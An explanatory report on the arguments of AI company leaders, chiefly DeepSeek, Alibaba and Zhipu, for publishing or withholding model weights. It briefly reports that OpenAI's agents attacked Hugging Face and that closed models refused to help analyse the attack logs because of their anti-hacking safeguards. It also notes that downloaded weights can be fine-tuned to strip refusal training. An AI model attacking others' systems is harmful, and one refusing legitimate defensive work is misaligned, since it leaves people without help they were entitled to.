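# How Chinese and American AI leaders justify open or closed model weights

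## What is released when a model's weights are released

The leading American AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep their most capable models on private servers and sell access. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (Z.ai in English), publish models of nearly the same ability for anyone to download. There are exceptions in both countries. Meta, an American company, helped popularize downloadable language models when it released Llama in 2023. OpenAI and Google now offer open models too, though not their best ones (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Alibaba publishes some of its models and sells only access to others.

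Since 2019 the heads of these companies have publicly defended their choices, for reasons ranging from the danger of misuse to their country's standing. Most of the arguments depend on a few facts about what others receive when a company publishes a model.

### Weights

Releasing a model's weights mainly means publishing a very large file of numbers. A language model is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Text is converted to numbers, each step multiplies those numbers by others, called weights, and adds up the results, and the last step produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights start out random. In training, a program runs the model over a vast amount of text, compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the weights hold most of what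 the model has learned. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes AI weights as learned parameters that overlay a model's architecture, the fixed plan of the arithmetic, to produce an output from an input.

The size of a model's weights limits who can run it. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than the working memory of any home computer. Anyone can download them, but running the model requires owning or renting a rack of specialised chips. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, from August 2026, is about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3 and can run on one good workstation.

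A weights file does not include the model's training text or the code used to clean that text and train the model. Nobody can reliably reconstruct either from the weights.

### One request by two routes

Suppose a small law firm uses a closed model, one whose weights stay with the developer, to summarize a lease. The firm's software sends the lease and a key identifying the firm's account to the developer's API, the interface that outside programs use to reach a model on the developer's servers. The developer's machines receive the lease in readable form. The developer can use filters to screen it before the model runs and monitoring to flag it afterwards, and the terms of service determine how much of it the developer keeps.

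The model then writes the summary without its weights leaving the server. The developer can retrain the model, replace it with a newer one or tighten its filters overnight, and the firm has to accept the new behaviour. The firm can change only its instructions, a few settings and whatever customisation the developer sells. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, API customers usually pay by use, and the vendor looks after infrastructure, updates and security.

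The developer can also close the firm's account, and a government can oblige it to. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026) recounts the clearest case so far. On 12 June 2026 a US export order required Anthropic to stop serving its model Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, Americans included, and businesses that had built on the model lost it without notice. The example comes from Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and firmly advocates open models. He chose it to support that position, but it accurately illustrates how businesses depend on the developer for access.

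If the firm instead uses an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, it fetches the file once, usually from a public repository such as Hugging Face, and loads it onto its own machines. The lease stays on those machines, so the developer does not see the request and need not know that the firm exists. James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist whom Krywko interviewed, cautions that users of a model of unclear origin might not know whether it will "phone home in some ways with our data". The firm can address that worry by disconnecting the machine from the network, which an API customer cannot do.

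The firm can also alter its copy of the model however it likes, and the developer cannot change that copy. If the developer later finds a serious flaw, it can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the old one. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, points out in GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) that a user can keep running the flawed version. The developer cannot refuse service either, because the firm runs its own copy.

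The firm running the model pays for chips and electricity, and the model's developer earns nothing from the request unless its licence demands a fee. The firm also takes on the work the vendor used to do, which appears to be a real burden. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports a developer survey in which 51 per cent of those using open models had got them into production, against 63 per cent for closed models. Mozilla, which ran the survey, blamed tooling and trust more than the quality of the models.

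A hosting company can also download the weights, run them on its own servers and sell access through an API. The host then sees what customers send, collects their payments and can refuse to serve them, although they can switch to another host that runs the same weights. The developer can be one of these hosts. Moonshot still sells subscriptions and API access to Kimi models whose weights it has released, and a request to Moonshot's API reaches Moonshot's servers just as a request to Claude reaches Anthropic's. Open weights let customers keep their data private, but only if they run the model themselves.

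### Open weights, open source and the licence

Open-source software comes with the human-readable code from which a programmer could rebuild it. A weights file offers no equivalent, and for AI the Open Source Initiative therefore asks for more. Its definition grants four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must provide three things:

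- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete code for preparing the data, training the model and running it;
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third item does not require the training data itself. A detailed description is enough when the data cannot be shared, for example because a hospital cannot publish patient records or because copyright law lets a company train on a text but not pass it on. Some people in the open-source movement wanted training data released without exception. The Open Source Initiative replied, in its FAQ on *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, that this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

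Even the softer standard excludes nearly every well-known release. Volunteers who tried out the definition found that OLMo, Pythia and T5, all made largely for research, met it. Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral, Microsoft's Phi-2 and xAI's Grok did not, because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. A Swiss public consortium came much closer to meeting the definition than most companies do when it released a national model with its weights, data and training code.

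Executives in both countries nevertheless say "open source" when they mean downloadable weights. The slip is easier in Chinese, where the everyday word 开源 (*kaiyuan*, literally "open source") commonly covers both. A 凤凰网 headline, *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), uses it for models such as Qwen and Kimi. A company leader who praises open source probably means open weights, unless the company released more than the weights.

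Open-weight models also differ in their licences, the legal terms on which the developer offers the file. The most permissive, such as the MIT licence, let anyone use, alter and sell the file if they keep a short notice attached. Others forbid commercial use, rule out certain applications or require large companies to negotiate separately. Mistral Medium 3.5, for example, has a modified MIT licence with an exception based on revenue. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, sorts open models into three categories in its table: non-commercial (Baichuan-7B, 2023), restricted use (Llama 2) and unrestricted (OpenAI's gpt-oss models of 2025).

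A licence deters misuse through the threat of legal action or damage to the user's reputation. The model runs equally well for someone who ignores the terms, so a licence may restrain a bank or a cloud provider but will do very little to stop a criminal. The legal basis for such licences is also unsettled, and the Open Source Initiative takes no position on whether copyright covers model parameters.

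### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small, specialised set of examples. It adjusts the existing weights and costs a small fraction of what the original training did. Researchers in Lausanne worked with the Red Cross to fine-tune an open medical model to follow the organisation's humanitarian guidelines. The practice is widespread. By late 2026, developers had built more than 170,000 derivative models on Alibaba's Qwen family, 凤凰网 reported.

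Whoever holds the weights can also use the same technique to try to remove a model's refusal training, which shapes the weights so that the model declines to help with, say, a cyberattack. The developer's filters and monitoring run on the server, so they are not part of the download. According to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), when Mistral opened the weights of Mistral Large 4 in late 2026, it reported that the model refused 96.6 per cent of harmful requests on average across three tests, but told anyone hosting it to build their own safeguards, since those on Mistral's API would not come with the file.

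Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends the "teacher" model many prompts, records the answers and trains a "student" to produce similar ones. The student ends up with its own weights and some of the teacher's skill. Because this requires only the answers, a developer can also distil a closed model through its API until the owner notices and blocks the accounts. Owners of closed models therefore regard distillation as a leak. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of distilling American models. Moonshot denied it, and GZERO Media reported that several researchers doubted the charge was technically plausible. Developers of open-weight models cannot stop distillation by blocking accounts, though their licences may prohibit it.

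### How far open models trail closed ones

The best closed models are still ahead of the best open ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests into one score. For each day in the period, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model available and found the latest date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This test is generous to open models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's main score to be strictly higher.

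The average gap was 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, a little above OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5).

Epoch AI's previous estimate of the lag, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Its *Open-weight models* list had no newer general figure by late November 2026, although in October Epoch put the lag in cyber capabilities alone at six to seven months. Other estimates from the second half of 2026 are similar. Mozilla calculated about 4.4 months from data on how long a task models can complete, and the Hugging Face report that 凤凰网 summarised gave two to five months. The engineer Sebastian Raschka found roughly two to six, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.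 Raschka measures each open model on the day its weights are released, while Epoch averages over every day, including the weeks when closed models advance and no new open model appears.

All of these figures probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and that closed laboratories do not always release their strongest systems. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models*, compared public with private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Four months is a reasonable estimate of the lag on public tests, but the lag on unfamiliar problems may be closer to seven or eight.

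### Releases and reversals, 2019 to 2026

The access terms below for GPT-4, Llama 2, gpt-oss, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Muse Spark follow Epoch AI's table of models.

| Date | Company | Model | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to November 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2 | Withheld the full model at first, then published it in stages |
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | Kept the weights private and sold access |
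| July 2023 | Meta | Llama 2 | Published the weights under a licence that restricts use |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | Published the weights |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | Published the weights, its first open language models since GPT-2 |
| March 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Kept the weights private and sold access |
| April 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark | Kept the weights private |
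| July 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Published the weights ten days after launch |
| August 2026 | Meta | Muse Glimmer | Published the weights |
| August 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-27B | Published the weights |
| November 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Published the weights |

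## DeepSeek: openness as research culture and a way to attract talent

Liang Wenfeng built up High-Flyer, one of China's largest quantitative hedge funds, before founding DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. He rarely speaks in public, and most of what is known about his reasons for publishing DeepSeek's models comes from a July 2024 interview with Waves (暗涌, *An Yong*), a sub-brand of the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, and a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors on 20 May 2026, around the time DeepSeek first took outside money. Like the heads of other Chinese developers, Liang wants outside companies to build on his models, but he defends openness mainly as a way to hold a research team together.

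### The 2024 interview

Two months before the interview, DeepSeek had released V2, a model that cost about 1 yuan per million tokens to run, roughly a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon cut their own prices. Part of the saving came from multi-head latent attention, a new design for the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. It needs only 5 to 13 per cent of the usual design's memory. DeepSeek had published the design, so Waves asked Liang what lasting advantage he had over competitors and whether they would quickly copy the design.

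His answer appears in English in *Deepseek*, a translation by ChinaTalk, a newsletter that covers Chinese technology. He argues that keeping a disruptive technology closed gives a company only a temporary lead. OpenAI closed its models but could not stop others from catching up. He sees the team as the lasting advantage, because its members build up know-how as they work and form an organisation that can innovate again. He therefore thinks DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing its papers and models. Engineers feel a great sense of accomplishment when others follow their work, and giving work away earns a company honour, which attracts people to it. He adds that technology has no real secrets, but that replicating it still takes time and money.

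The translations differ slightly on the last step. In ChinaTalk's version, Liang calls open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and speaks of its "cultural attraction". *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a January 2025 Reuters report reprinted by Fidelity, uses "cultural practice" and "soft power" instead. "Soft power" makes the remark sound like diplomacy. ChinaTalk's wording fits the context better, since Liang had just been talking about what engineers find rewarding.

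Most of this supports publishing research more directly than publishing weights. Google's researchers became famous for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, because they described it in a paper. A company could publish its methods, keep its weights private and sell access to its models, and still offer its staff much of the recognition Liang describes. Releasing the weights does add something, since outsiders can then test the engineers' claims and build on the result at once.

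Liang also had a national reason. He told Waves that for more than thirty years, Chinese companies had waited for better hardware and software from abroad and then made money from applications. Those advances had come from generations of engineers in Western-led technical communities. As its economy grew, he said, China should become "a contributor instead of freeriding". He thought the real gap in Chinese AI was between originality and imitation, rather than the one or two years people often cited. He also saw a practical disadvantage in always following. Nvidia leads in chips, he said, because a whole community of engineers and companies can see which techniques are coming next, while many Chinese chip projects struggle with second-hand information.

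Waves pointed out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had both moved from open to closed models, and asked whether DeepSeek would do the same. "We will not change to closed source," Liang replied.

### Is the 2026 transcript genuine?

The second text, a 42-page PDF of the investor meeting that spread across the Chinese internet around 23 July 2026, needs more caution. According to a note in the file, which 姚 (2026) describes in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋*, speech-recognition software transcribed a recording of about three hours and 44 minutes, an AI system tidied the result, and names and numbers may contain errors. 姚 searched for the recording and found neither the audio nor any public confirmation from Liang or DeepSeek. Readers had accepted the file largely because its enormous goals and personal modesty sounded like Liang. That is weak evidence, since a forger would imitate the same manner.

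Better evidence comes from an institution that had invested in DeepSeek, which told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that the meeting took place in May and that the content was genuine. Bloomberg Law, citing anonymous sources, had also reported on 22 May, two months before the leak, that Liang had reaffirmed open source and AGI as goals in at least one meeting with investors. The 52 remarks from the meeting that elsewhere collected through its own contacts in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026) are weaker evidence. Many match the PDF so closely that both texts could come from the same recording or transcript. Spider's Web's *DeepSeek miał być wart 74 mld dol. Jeden wyciek zmienił wszystko* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed the full text. The substance is probably authentic, but individual words and figures may be wrong.

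Some transcription errors are easy to spot. In one exchange, an investor asks how DeepSeek should divide its researchers between an unsolved problem and catching up with "MILES" and "Office". The software almost certainly mistranscribed Mythos and Opus, two Anthropic models. The Low Down, a Momentum Works newsletter that translated part of the transcript, kept the names and explained "MILES" as DeepSeek's own training framework.

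The versions also differ on how firmly Liang committed to openness. In the full Chinese text, hosted by the investor platform Gelonghui, he says that DeepSeek will stay open and that its strongest model will *probably* be open too (可能, which can also mean "may"). Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, which relies on the state-owned outlet Yicai, similarly says "likely". The versions in elsewhere and another Chinese digest, 机构调研记's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), drop the hedge and list closing the models among the things Liang flatly refuses to do. The Low Down's selection leaves out his main remarks on openness. If the full text is right, Liang was less categorical in 2026 than he had been in 2024.

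### Restraint and the odds of AGI

Liang told the investors that a shared vision holds DeepSeek together more than any formal structure does, and that this vision requires openness. He compared DeepSeek with another company, whose name is blanked out in the text, that also publishes its models but seems to do so under pressure.

Liang then argued that openness raises DeepSeek's chances of building AGI. In his view, AI might one day account for a tenth of the economy, but others would find ways to stop any one company from keeping that much for itself. A company that wants 5 per cent of world GDP will lose to one that would settle for 1 per cent, which will lose to one content with 0.1 per cent, and so on until a company takes too little to survive. He therefore thinks a company should limit its own share from the start, which he calls restraint (克制). For him, this includes releasing open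 models and keeping prices low, which please the public and other developers, make DeepSeek's employees proud of their work, and keep them together.

Liang says keeping the team together is the company's one essential interest. As long as nobody leaves, he says, DeepSeek will certainly achieve AGI, sooner or later. This extends his 2024 argument about the team to a larger goal. In 2024 he also said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing. In 2026 he describes publishing as giving up some gains (让利) in exchange for better odds, although elsewhere in the same meeting he insists that DeepSeek has lost no business by it.

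Liang Wenfeng offers little evidence that openness helps DeepSeek keep employees. He says fewer people leave DeepSeek than leave its competitors, but gives no figures. He describes employees cheering in the company chat when he cut a model's price to a quarter, which shows that they like their work to be widely used. But he attributes the lower risk of departures to the funding round, which gave employees valuable share options. He adds that most of them are not there only for the money and want to work where AGI seems achievable.

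DeepSeek has other attractions for researchers. In 2024 Liang said that top researchers come for the hardest problems, and that anyone on the team could use the company's chips without approval. In 2026 he said that assigned work should take up no more than half of an employee's time. It is not clear from either text how much openness helps recruitment apart from these conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic have also recruited some of the strongest teams in the field while keeping the weights of their best models private. Openness probably helps DeepSeek to recruit, especially among young researchers who are not yet well known, but Liang has not shown that it is necessary.

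### Why a copied model need not cost DeepSeek its customers

Liang said that DeepSeek releases the same model it runs for its own customers and would not keep a better version for itself. If that is true, any company with enough chips can offer exactly what DeepSeek sells. Liang was not worried, because he thinks running the model cheaply is much harder than downloading it.

Liang supported this with rough arithmetic. DeepSeek sets its API prices so that a newly bought server earns back its cost in ten months. He equates this with "six times" profit, which is right if the server runs for five years, or sixty months, and one ignores electricity and other running costs. He believes DeepSeek's engineers have made its service so efficient that Alibaba or Tencent would pay several times as much to run the same model. If DeepSeek charges six times its costs, a host whose costs are seven times DeepSeek's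 would lose money by matching that price. But if DeepSeek charged a hundred times its costs, a host whose costs were twenty times DeepSeek's could undercut it and still make a large profit. By Liang's account, openness is harmless only while DeepSeek keeps its margins moderate.

DeepSeek's earlier figures roughly agree with this. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the company calculated in February 2025 that R1's API had a profit margin of 545 per cent, meaning income was about six and a half times cost. The argument also depends on rival hosts' costs, for which Liang gave only his estimate.

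Liang explained why rivals might fail to match DeepSeek even though the methods are public. He said very small companies lack the engineers, very large ones struggle to organise the work, and a company of DeepSeek's size is in the "sweet point" between them. A heading elsewhere applies this phrase to open source itself, but in the full transcript Liang is talking about cheap deployment.

Liang also gave an example from 2025. Tencent, which has far more users, could have run DeepSeek's open model and taken its chatbot customers, but he says people kept using DeepSeek's own service even though the company put little effort into it. The example is encouraging, but DeepSeek was hardly trying to earn money from the chatbot, and business customers comparing API prices may be less loyal.

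Two of Liang's other statements weaken the argument. He wants outside hosts to run DeepSeek's models well, and he offers to explain the methods even to competitors such as Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot if they cannot reproduce them. As they learn, DeepSeek's lower costs protect it less. He replies that the market is large enough for everyone. He also says he sees no benefit in closing a model. But publishing its best model helps a company's competitors catch up sooner, and Liang ranks time second, after cost, among the factors that will finally separate AI companies, because being a few months earlier or later matters.

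Publishing its weights may not hurt DeepSeek much for now. In a single answer, Liang put the company anywhere from six months to two years behind the American leaders, who therefore have little to learn from its weights. Its Chinese competitors can gain more. If DeepSeek ever took the lead, publishing would hurt it much more, and Liang would have to base his case for openness more on the team.

### Does the argument depend on DeepSeek's funding?

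High-Flyer was funding DeepSeek entirely when Liang gave his 2024 interview to Waves. He said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but American bans on chip exports were. Few other start-ups could give away their main product without investors asking when it would make money. In March 2025, Nover's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment* cited a Wall Street Journal report that Liang hesitated to accept outside money because it might change the policy of free, open models.

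DeepSeek needs such backing despite the high margins on its API, because those margins account only for the cost of answering customers' requests, and it also has to pay for research and training. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek would need revenue of about a billion dollars a year to cover all its costs, and that several hundred million was likely in 2026 if it could buy more chips. Someone has to fund the shortfall. Any employer can make the argument about engineers' pride, but one without a rich and patient owner may not be able to act on it for long.

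DeepSeek's first outside funding round shows little about whether openness can last without such an owner. Sinocism (2026), translating an article from the Chinese outlet Guiji Guancha, reports that DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion. Liang contributed 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital 3 billion each. The company was valued at about 367.5 billion yuan before the investment, so the outsiders' roughly 30 billion would have bought about 7 per cent of it. Liang said that he had chosen investors whose interests fitted DeepSeek's. He told them that he would not maximise profit and that the strongest models would probably be open, and the round still sold out. The investors accepted this policy but had little power to change it.

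Later investors may have more influence. Liang said that even the whole 50 billion yuan would not pay for a model as large as the biggest American ones, so DeepSeek will probably need to raise more. It had begun to arrange a second round of at least 10 billion yuan, at a valuation of 480 billion or more, but Liang stopped it after the transcript leaked. *인재아닌 자원 격차” ‘딥시크’ 창업자 발언 유출에 모금 중단* (윤, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that he disliked the coverage of his remarks about relying on Nvidia chips and trailing the United States. His decision does not seem to have been about openness.

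One investor asked how Liang would balance research against the demands of public shareholders if DeepSeek listed on a stock exchange. Liang thought it could satisfy both. If technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could put all its effort into selling API access, which he believed could support a listed company on its own. But open weights would hurt DeepSeek most in that case, because without a new model to replace the old one, other hosts would have years to learn how to run it cheaply.

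Several commentators have found Liang's statements hard to reconcile with one another or with DeepSeek's reputation. Guiji Guancha wrote that the funding round broke his earlier principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization". Spider's Web pointed out that his complaints about scarce chips fit poorly with the popular story since R1 that DeepSeek had shown how to match American laboratories with far fewer resources. ChinaTalk warned against taking literally his remark that the government would not give DeepSeek a cent, and thought he meant to reassure investors about the company's finances. A national AI investment fund did put 1 billion yuan into the round, though it was buying shares, not giving a grant.

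### What Liang leaves out

Liang does not discuss in either text what someone might do with downloaded weights, such as prepare a cyberattack. ChinaTalk noted that the dangers of AGI never came up in four hours of talk with investors. He came closest when he said that DeepSeek acts out of great goodwill towards the world and wants to make something useful to people.

He told the investors that models able to keep learning would eventually do everything people can do, including developing their own successors, and he described this as a gradual singularity. In the same meeting he said that DeepSeek's strongest model would probably be open. ChinaTalk reads him as assuming that AGI will be open too. He did not say whether anyone should be able to download a model that can improve itself.

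His case for openness leaves out possible harm to other people, which is the main reason some American companies give for keeping their weights private. The only downside of publishing a model that he considers is the revenue DeepSeek might lose. Neither Waves nor the investors asked him about misuse, so he may have a view he did not state, and DeepSeek may test its models for dangerous abilities.

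## Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax: openness as a way to win users and developers

Liang Wenfeng's case for openness is mainly about the people inside DeepSeek, while the leaders of China's other large developers talk more about people outside their companies. No company can afford to adapt its model to every trade, find every fault in it and buy enough chips for everyone who wants to use it. The argument is that if a company publishes the weights, other people will do much of that work at their own expense, and some of them will become paying customers. City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026), a sympathetic account from a Chinese outlet, describes the plan as making money from the ecosystem of developers, hosting firms, chip makers and products that build on a model, instead of from exclusive access to it.

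### From a free download to a paying customer

Alibaba began publishing its Qwen models on 3 August 2023. Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on them, attributed much of what followed to luck in a talk at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. The talk appears in English in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Lin said his team had trained a model of 1.8 billion parameters only to test ideas before trying them on one of 7 billion. He thought the smaller model was almost useless, but a junior colleague suggested publishing it because many master's and doctoral students lacked the computing power to experiment with anything larger, and a small model might help them graduate on time. Phone makers later told Alibaba that 7 billion parameters were too many for them and 1.8 billion too few, so it made a model in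 between.

Once people have a model, they can adapt it to purposes its developer would never have time for. Xiong Yihui's company JuriLu Technology sells software for making short online dramas. Acting that suits a film or a stage play looks wrong in these dramas, so JuriLu fine-tunes Alibaba's open video model to get the acting right. Wang Qian, founder of Invariant Robot, builds models that control robots. Their language ability and some of their vision come from open models, mainly Qwen. He says he could not do this with a closed model, because he has to merge it with his own.

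Companies that run their own copies also supply the computing power, so the number of users can grow without the developer buying more hardware.

Outside users pass some of what they learn back to the developer. Lin says his team would never have noticed a fault in a Qwen image-editing model without the open-source community. When a user asked the model to remove a person from a photograph, the rest of the picture moved slightly, which showed as a blur when someone laid the new image over the original. Professional photo editors need the two to line up exactly. Lin says a later version largely fixed the problem. Korean developers also told him that they had not built on Qwen because it could not handle Korean, and friends in Pakistan kept asking for Urdu. The Qwen3 series covers 119 languages and dialects.

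Lin's examples are good evidence that a wide user base improves a model, but weaker evidence for publishing weights. A customer using an API can also complain about a blurred photograph or ask for Urdu. Open weights matter more when outsiders have to change or inspect the model itself, as JuriLu and Invariant Robot do, but those outsiders may not share their improvements. *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged basing one of its top products on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot gained prestige from this, but it is less clear whether it gained any code or data.

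Prestige has some commercial value, since a company that has heard of a model through other people's products may go directly to its developer. City News Service expects many customers to prefer a managed API to running an enormous model themselves, and to pay for help with deployment, fine-tuning and long-term support. This is plausible, but any competent host can sell the same services, so to win these customers the developer has to be the best or best-known host, or own something else they need.

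### Alibaba's cloud

Besides its models, Alibaba owns one of China's largest cloud businesses, which rents out computers. Two of its cloud executives explained their open models on a programme that the state broadcaster CCTV aired on 25 January 2026. Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation* translates the discussion.

Zhou Jingren, chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud division, first argued that openness serves the public interest. Only a few companies can pay for the computing power that AI now requires, he said, so the most advanced technology could end up with a handful of giants. He thinks a technology this important "shouldn't be owned by only a few players". His ecosystem argument was that publishing models lets far more developers contribute ideas and lets companies experiment cheaply before they commit. He added that many Chinese companies had since followed Alibaba, and that Chinese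 models might now help to set technical standards.

His colleague Zhang Liang described what Alibaba sells to the people this attracts. Customers who can manage computers themselves rent them through Alibaba's PAI platform to run open models. Those who can write software but do not want to run a model use an API platform, Bailian. Companies with no technical staff buy finished products. A business can therefore start with a free Qwen download and later pay Alibaba for any of these. Zhou said he wanted Alibaba Cloud to provide the "water, electricity, and fuel" of AI.

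Qian Dongqi, chairman of the robot-vacuum maker Ecovacs, said on the programme that his company had spent about 1 million yuan on calls to large models in the previous three months and might spend 10 million in 2026. Ecovacs uses Qwen more than any other Chinese model. Qian likes being able to modify it and partly run it on his own machines, but he still pays for tokens. He did not say how much of the money goes to Alibaba.

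Openness is much safer for a company that also has a cloud business. Alibaba earns money when customers rent its servers, whether they run Qwen or a competitor's open model. It earns nothing directly from a customer who runs Qwen on Amazon's servers, but that customer becomes familiar with Alibaba's models and may need a cloud in China later. A start-up that only makes models doesn't have this second source of income.

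The programme was friendly to Alibaba. The company's executives sat beside their own customers on state television, and nobody asked what Alibaba lost by publishing its weights. The customers gave specific and believable reasons for wanting open weights, but those reasons do not show that Alibaba earns more by publishing them than it would by selling access alone. The host praised Qwen for "sticking firmly with open source" after Meta had turned towards closed models, but two months later Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen 3.6 Plus private.

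### Warnings at the AGI-Next summit

Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded Zhipu and is its chief scientist, told the audience at AGI-Next that the gap with American laboratories "might still be widening". He said this even though Zhipu had just listed its shares in Hong Kong and Chinese open models had done well throughout 2025. Some people looked at the latest open releases and thought China had overtaken the United States, he said, but most American models were still closed: "We're playing in open source to make ourselves feel good".

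Tang seems to mean that Chinese companies have succeeded with open models, a field the strongest American companies have mostly not entered. A Chinese model can top every list of downloadable models and still be well behind the systems OpenAI or Anthropic sell, and further behind whatever they are testing privately. A second reason may be that American laboratories can read Chinese papers and examine Chinese weights, while Chinese laboratories learn much less from closed American models. In the summary in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), Tang makes the milder claim that the gap "may not have narrowed", but in both versions he rejects open-model success as proof of parity.

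When the moderator asked Lin Junyang how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, he said 20 per cent and called that very optimistic. His main reason was computing power. He estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much, and that American laboratories used much of theirs for research on next-generation models. At Alibaba, filling customer orders used up most of its computing power. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, thought the chances of a Chinese lead were "quite high", provided that China could make advanced chips and find more people willing to take risks.

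Yao made another point that complicates the ecosystem argument, although he was not discussing openness. In his example, an engineer has ten tasks a day. The best model completes eight or nine, and a slightly weaker one completes five or six. The engineer doesn't know in advance which tasks the weaker model will get wrong, so checking its work takes up much of the time it was supposed to save. Yao has found that many Americans will therefore pay $200 a month for the best model when a lesser one costs $20 or $50. If he is right, an open model a few months behind the leaders could attract a huge number of users and still fail to win the customers who pay most.

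Companies that need to alter a model or keep their data in-house are an exception. Wang Qian cannot use a closed model in his robots at any price, even if it is better. Yang Qiang, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology who spoke on the same panel as Yao, expected open models to spread in healthcare and finance, where organisations hold sensitive data and often lack the resources to build their own large model.

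### Zhipu and MiniMax

Six months after his warning, Tang argued for openness in a memo to Zhipu's staff. Chinese outlets reported the memo on 11 July 2026, and Bloomberg reviewed it. According to Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*, Tang wrote that Zhipu was choosing "a different path" and would try to extend the limits of intelligence while "making frontier capabilities as open and widely accessible as possible". Zhipu had already released its best model, GLM-5.2, for anyone to download and use commercially.

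Tang argued that real security comes from many people taking part, sharing and overseeing the technology, not from technical barriers. The Hugging Face break-in that July supports his argument. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company wanted to examine the logs, but leading closed models refused to help because the request triggered their anti-hacking safeguards. Hugging Face used a Zhipu model on its own machines instead, as ChinaTalk's *Why a Chinese AI Lab’s Product Lead Thinks AGI is “Inevitable”* recounts. But an attacker could have downloaded the same model, so one case cannot settle whether openness makes people safer overall.

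Tang wrote less in the memo about how openness would bring in revenue. He told his staff that for the next two years Zhipu would concentrate on agents, long tasks and models that train themselves, rather than try to make quick money from applications. This postpones the last step of the ecosystem argument, in which users become customers. Zhipu could afford to wait because investors were still willing to fund it. It had announced a $4 billion share sale in Hong Kong and planned a second listing in Shanghai.

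Tang may also have been writing for officials. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, notes that the memo appeared just as Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models. Tang reminded readers that Zhipu, which he started with state backing, had been founded on the principle that AI should serve national strategy. A company whose reputation depends on foreign developers would have a lot to lose from such limits, and would naturally defend openness on patriotic grounds.

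MiniMax is the least documented of the four. City News Service reports that it is developing a 2.7-trillion-parameter model, about the size of Kimi K3, but quotes none of its leaders. The ecosystem argument would suit a young company like MiniMax, but it comes from other people and shouldn't be attributed to MiniMax's founders.

### Moonshot's bet on volume

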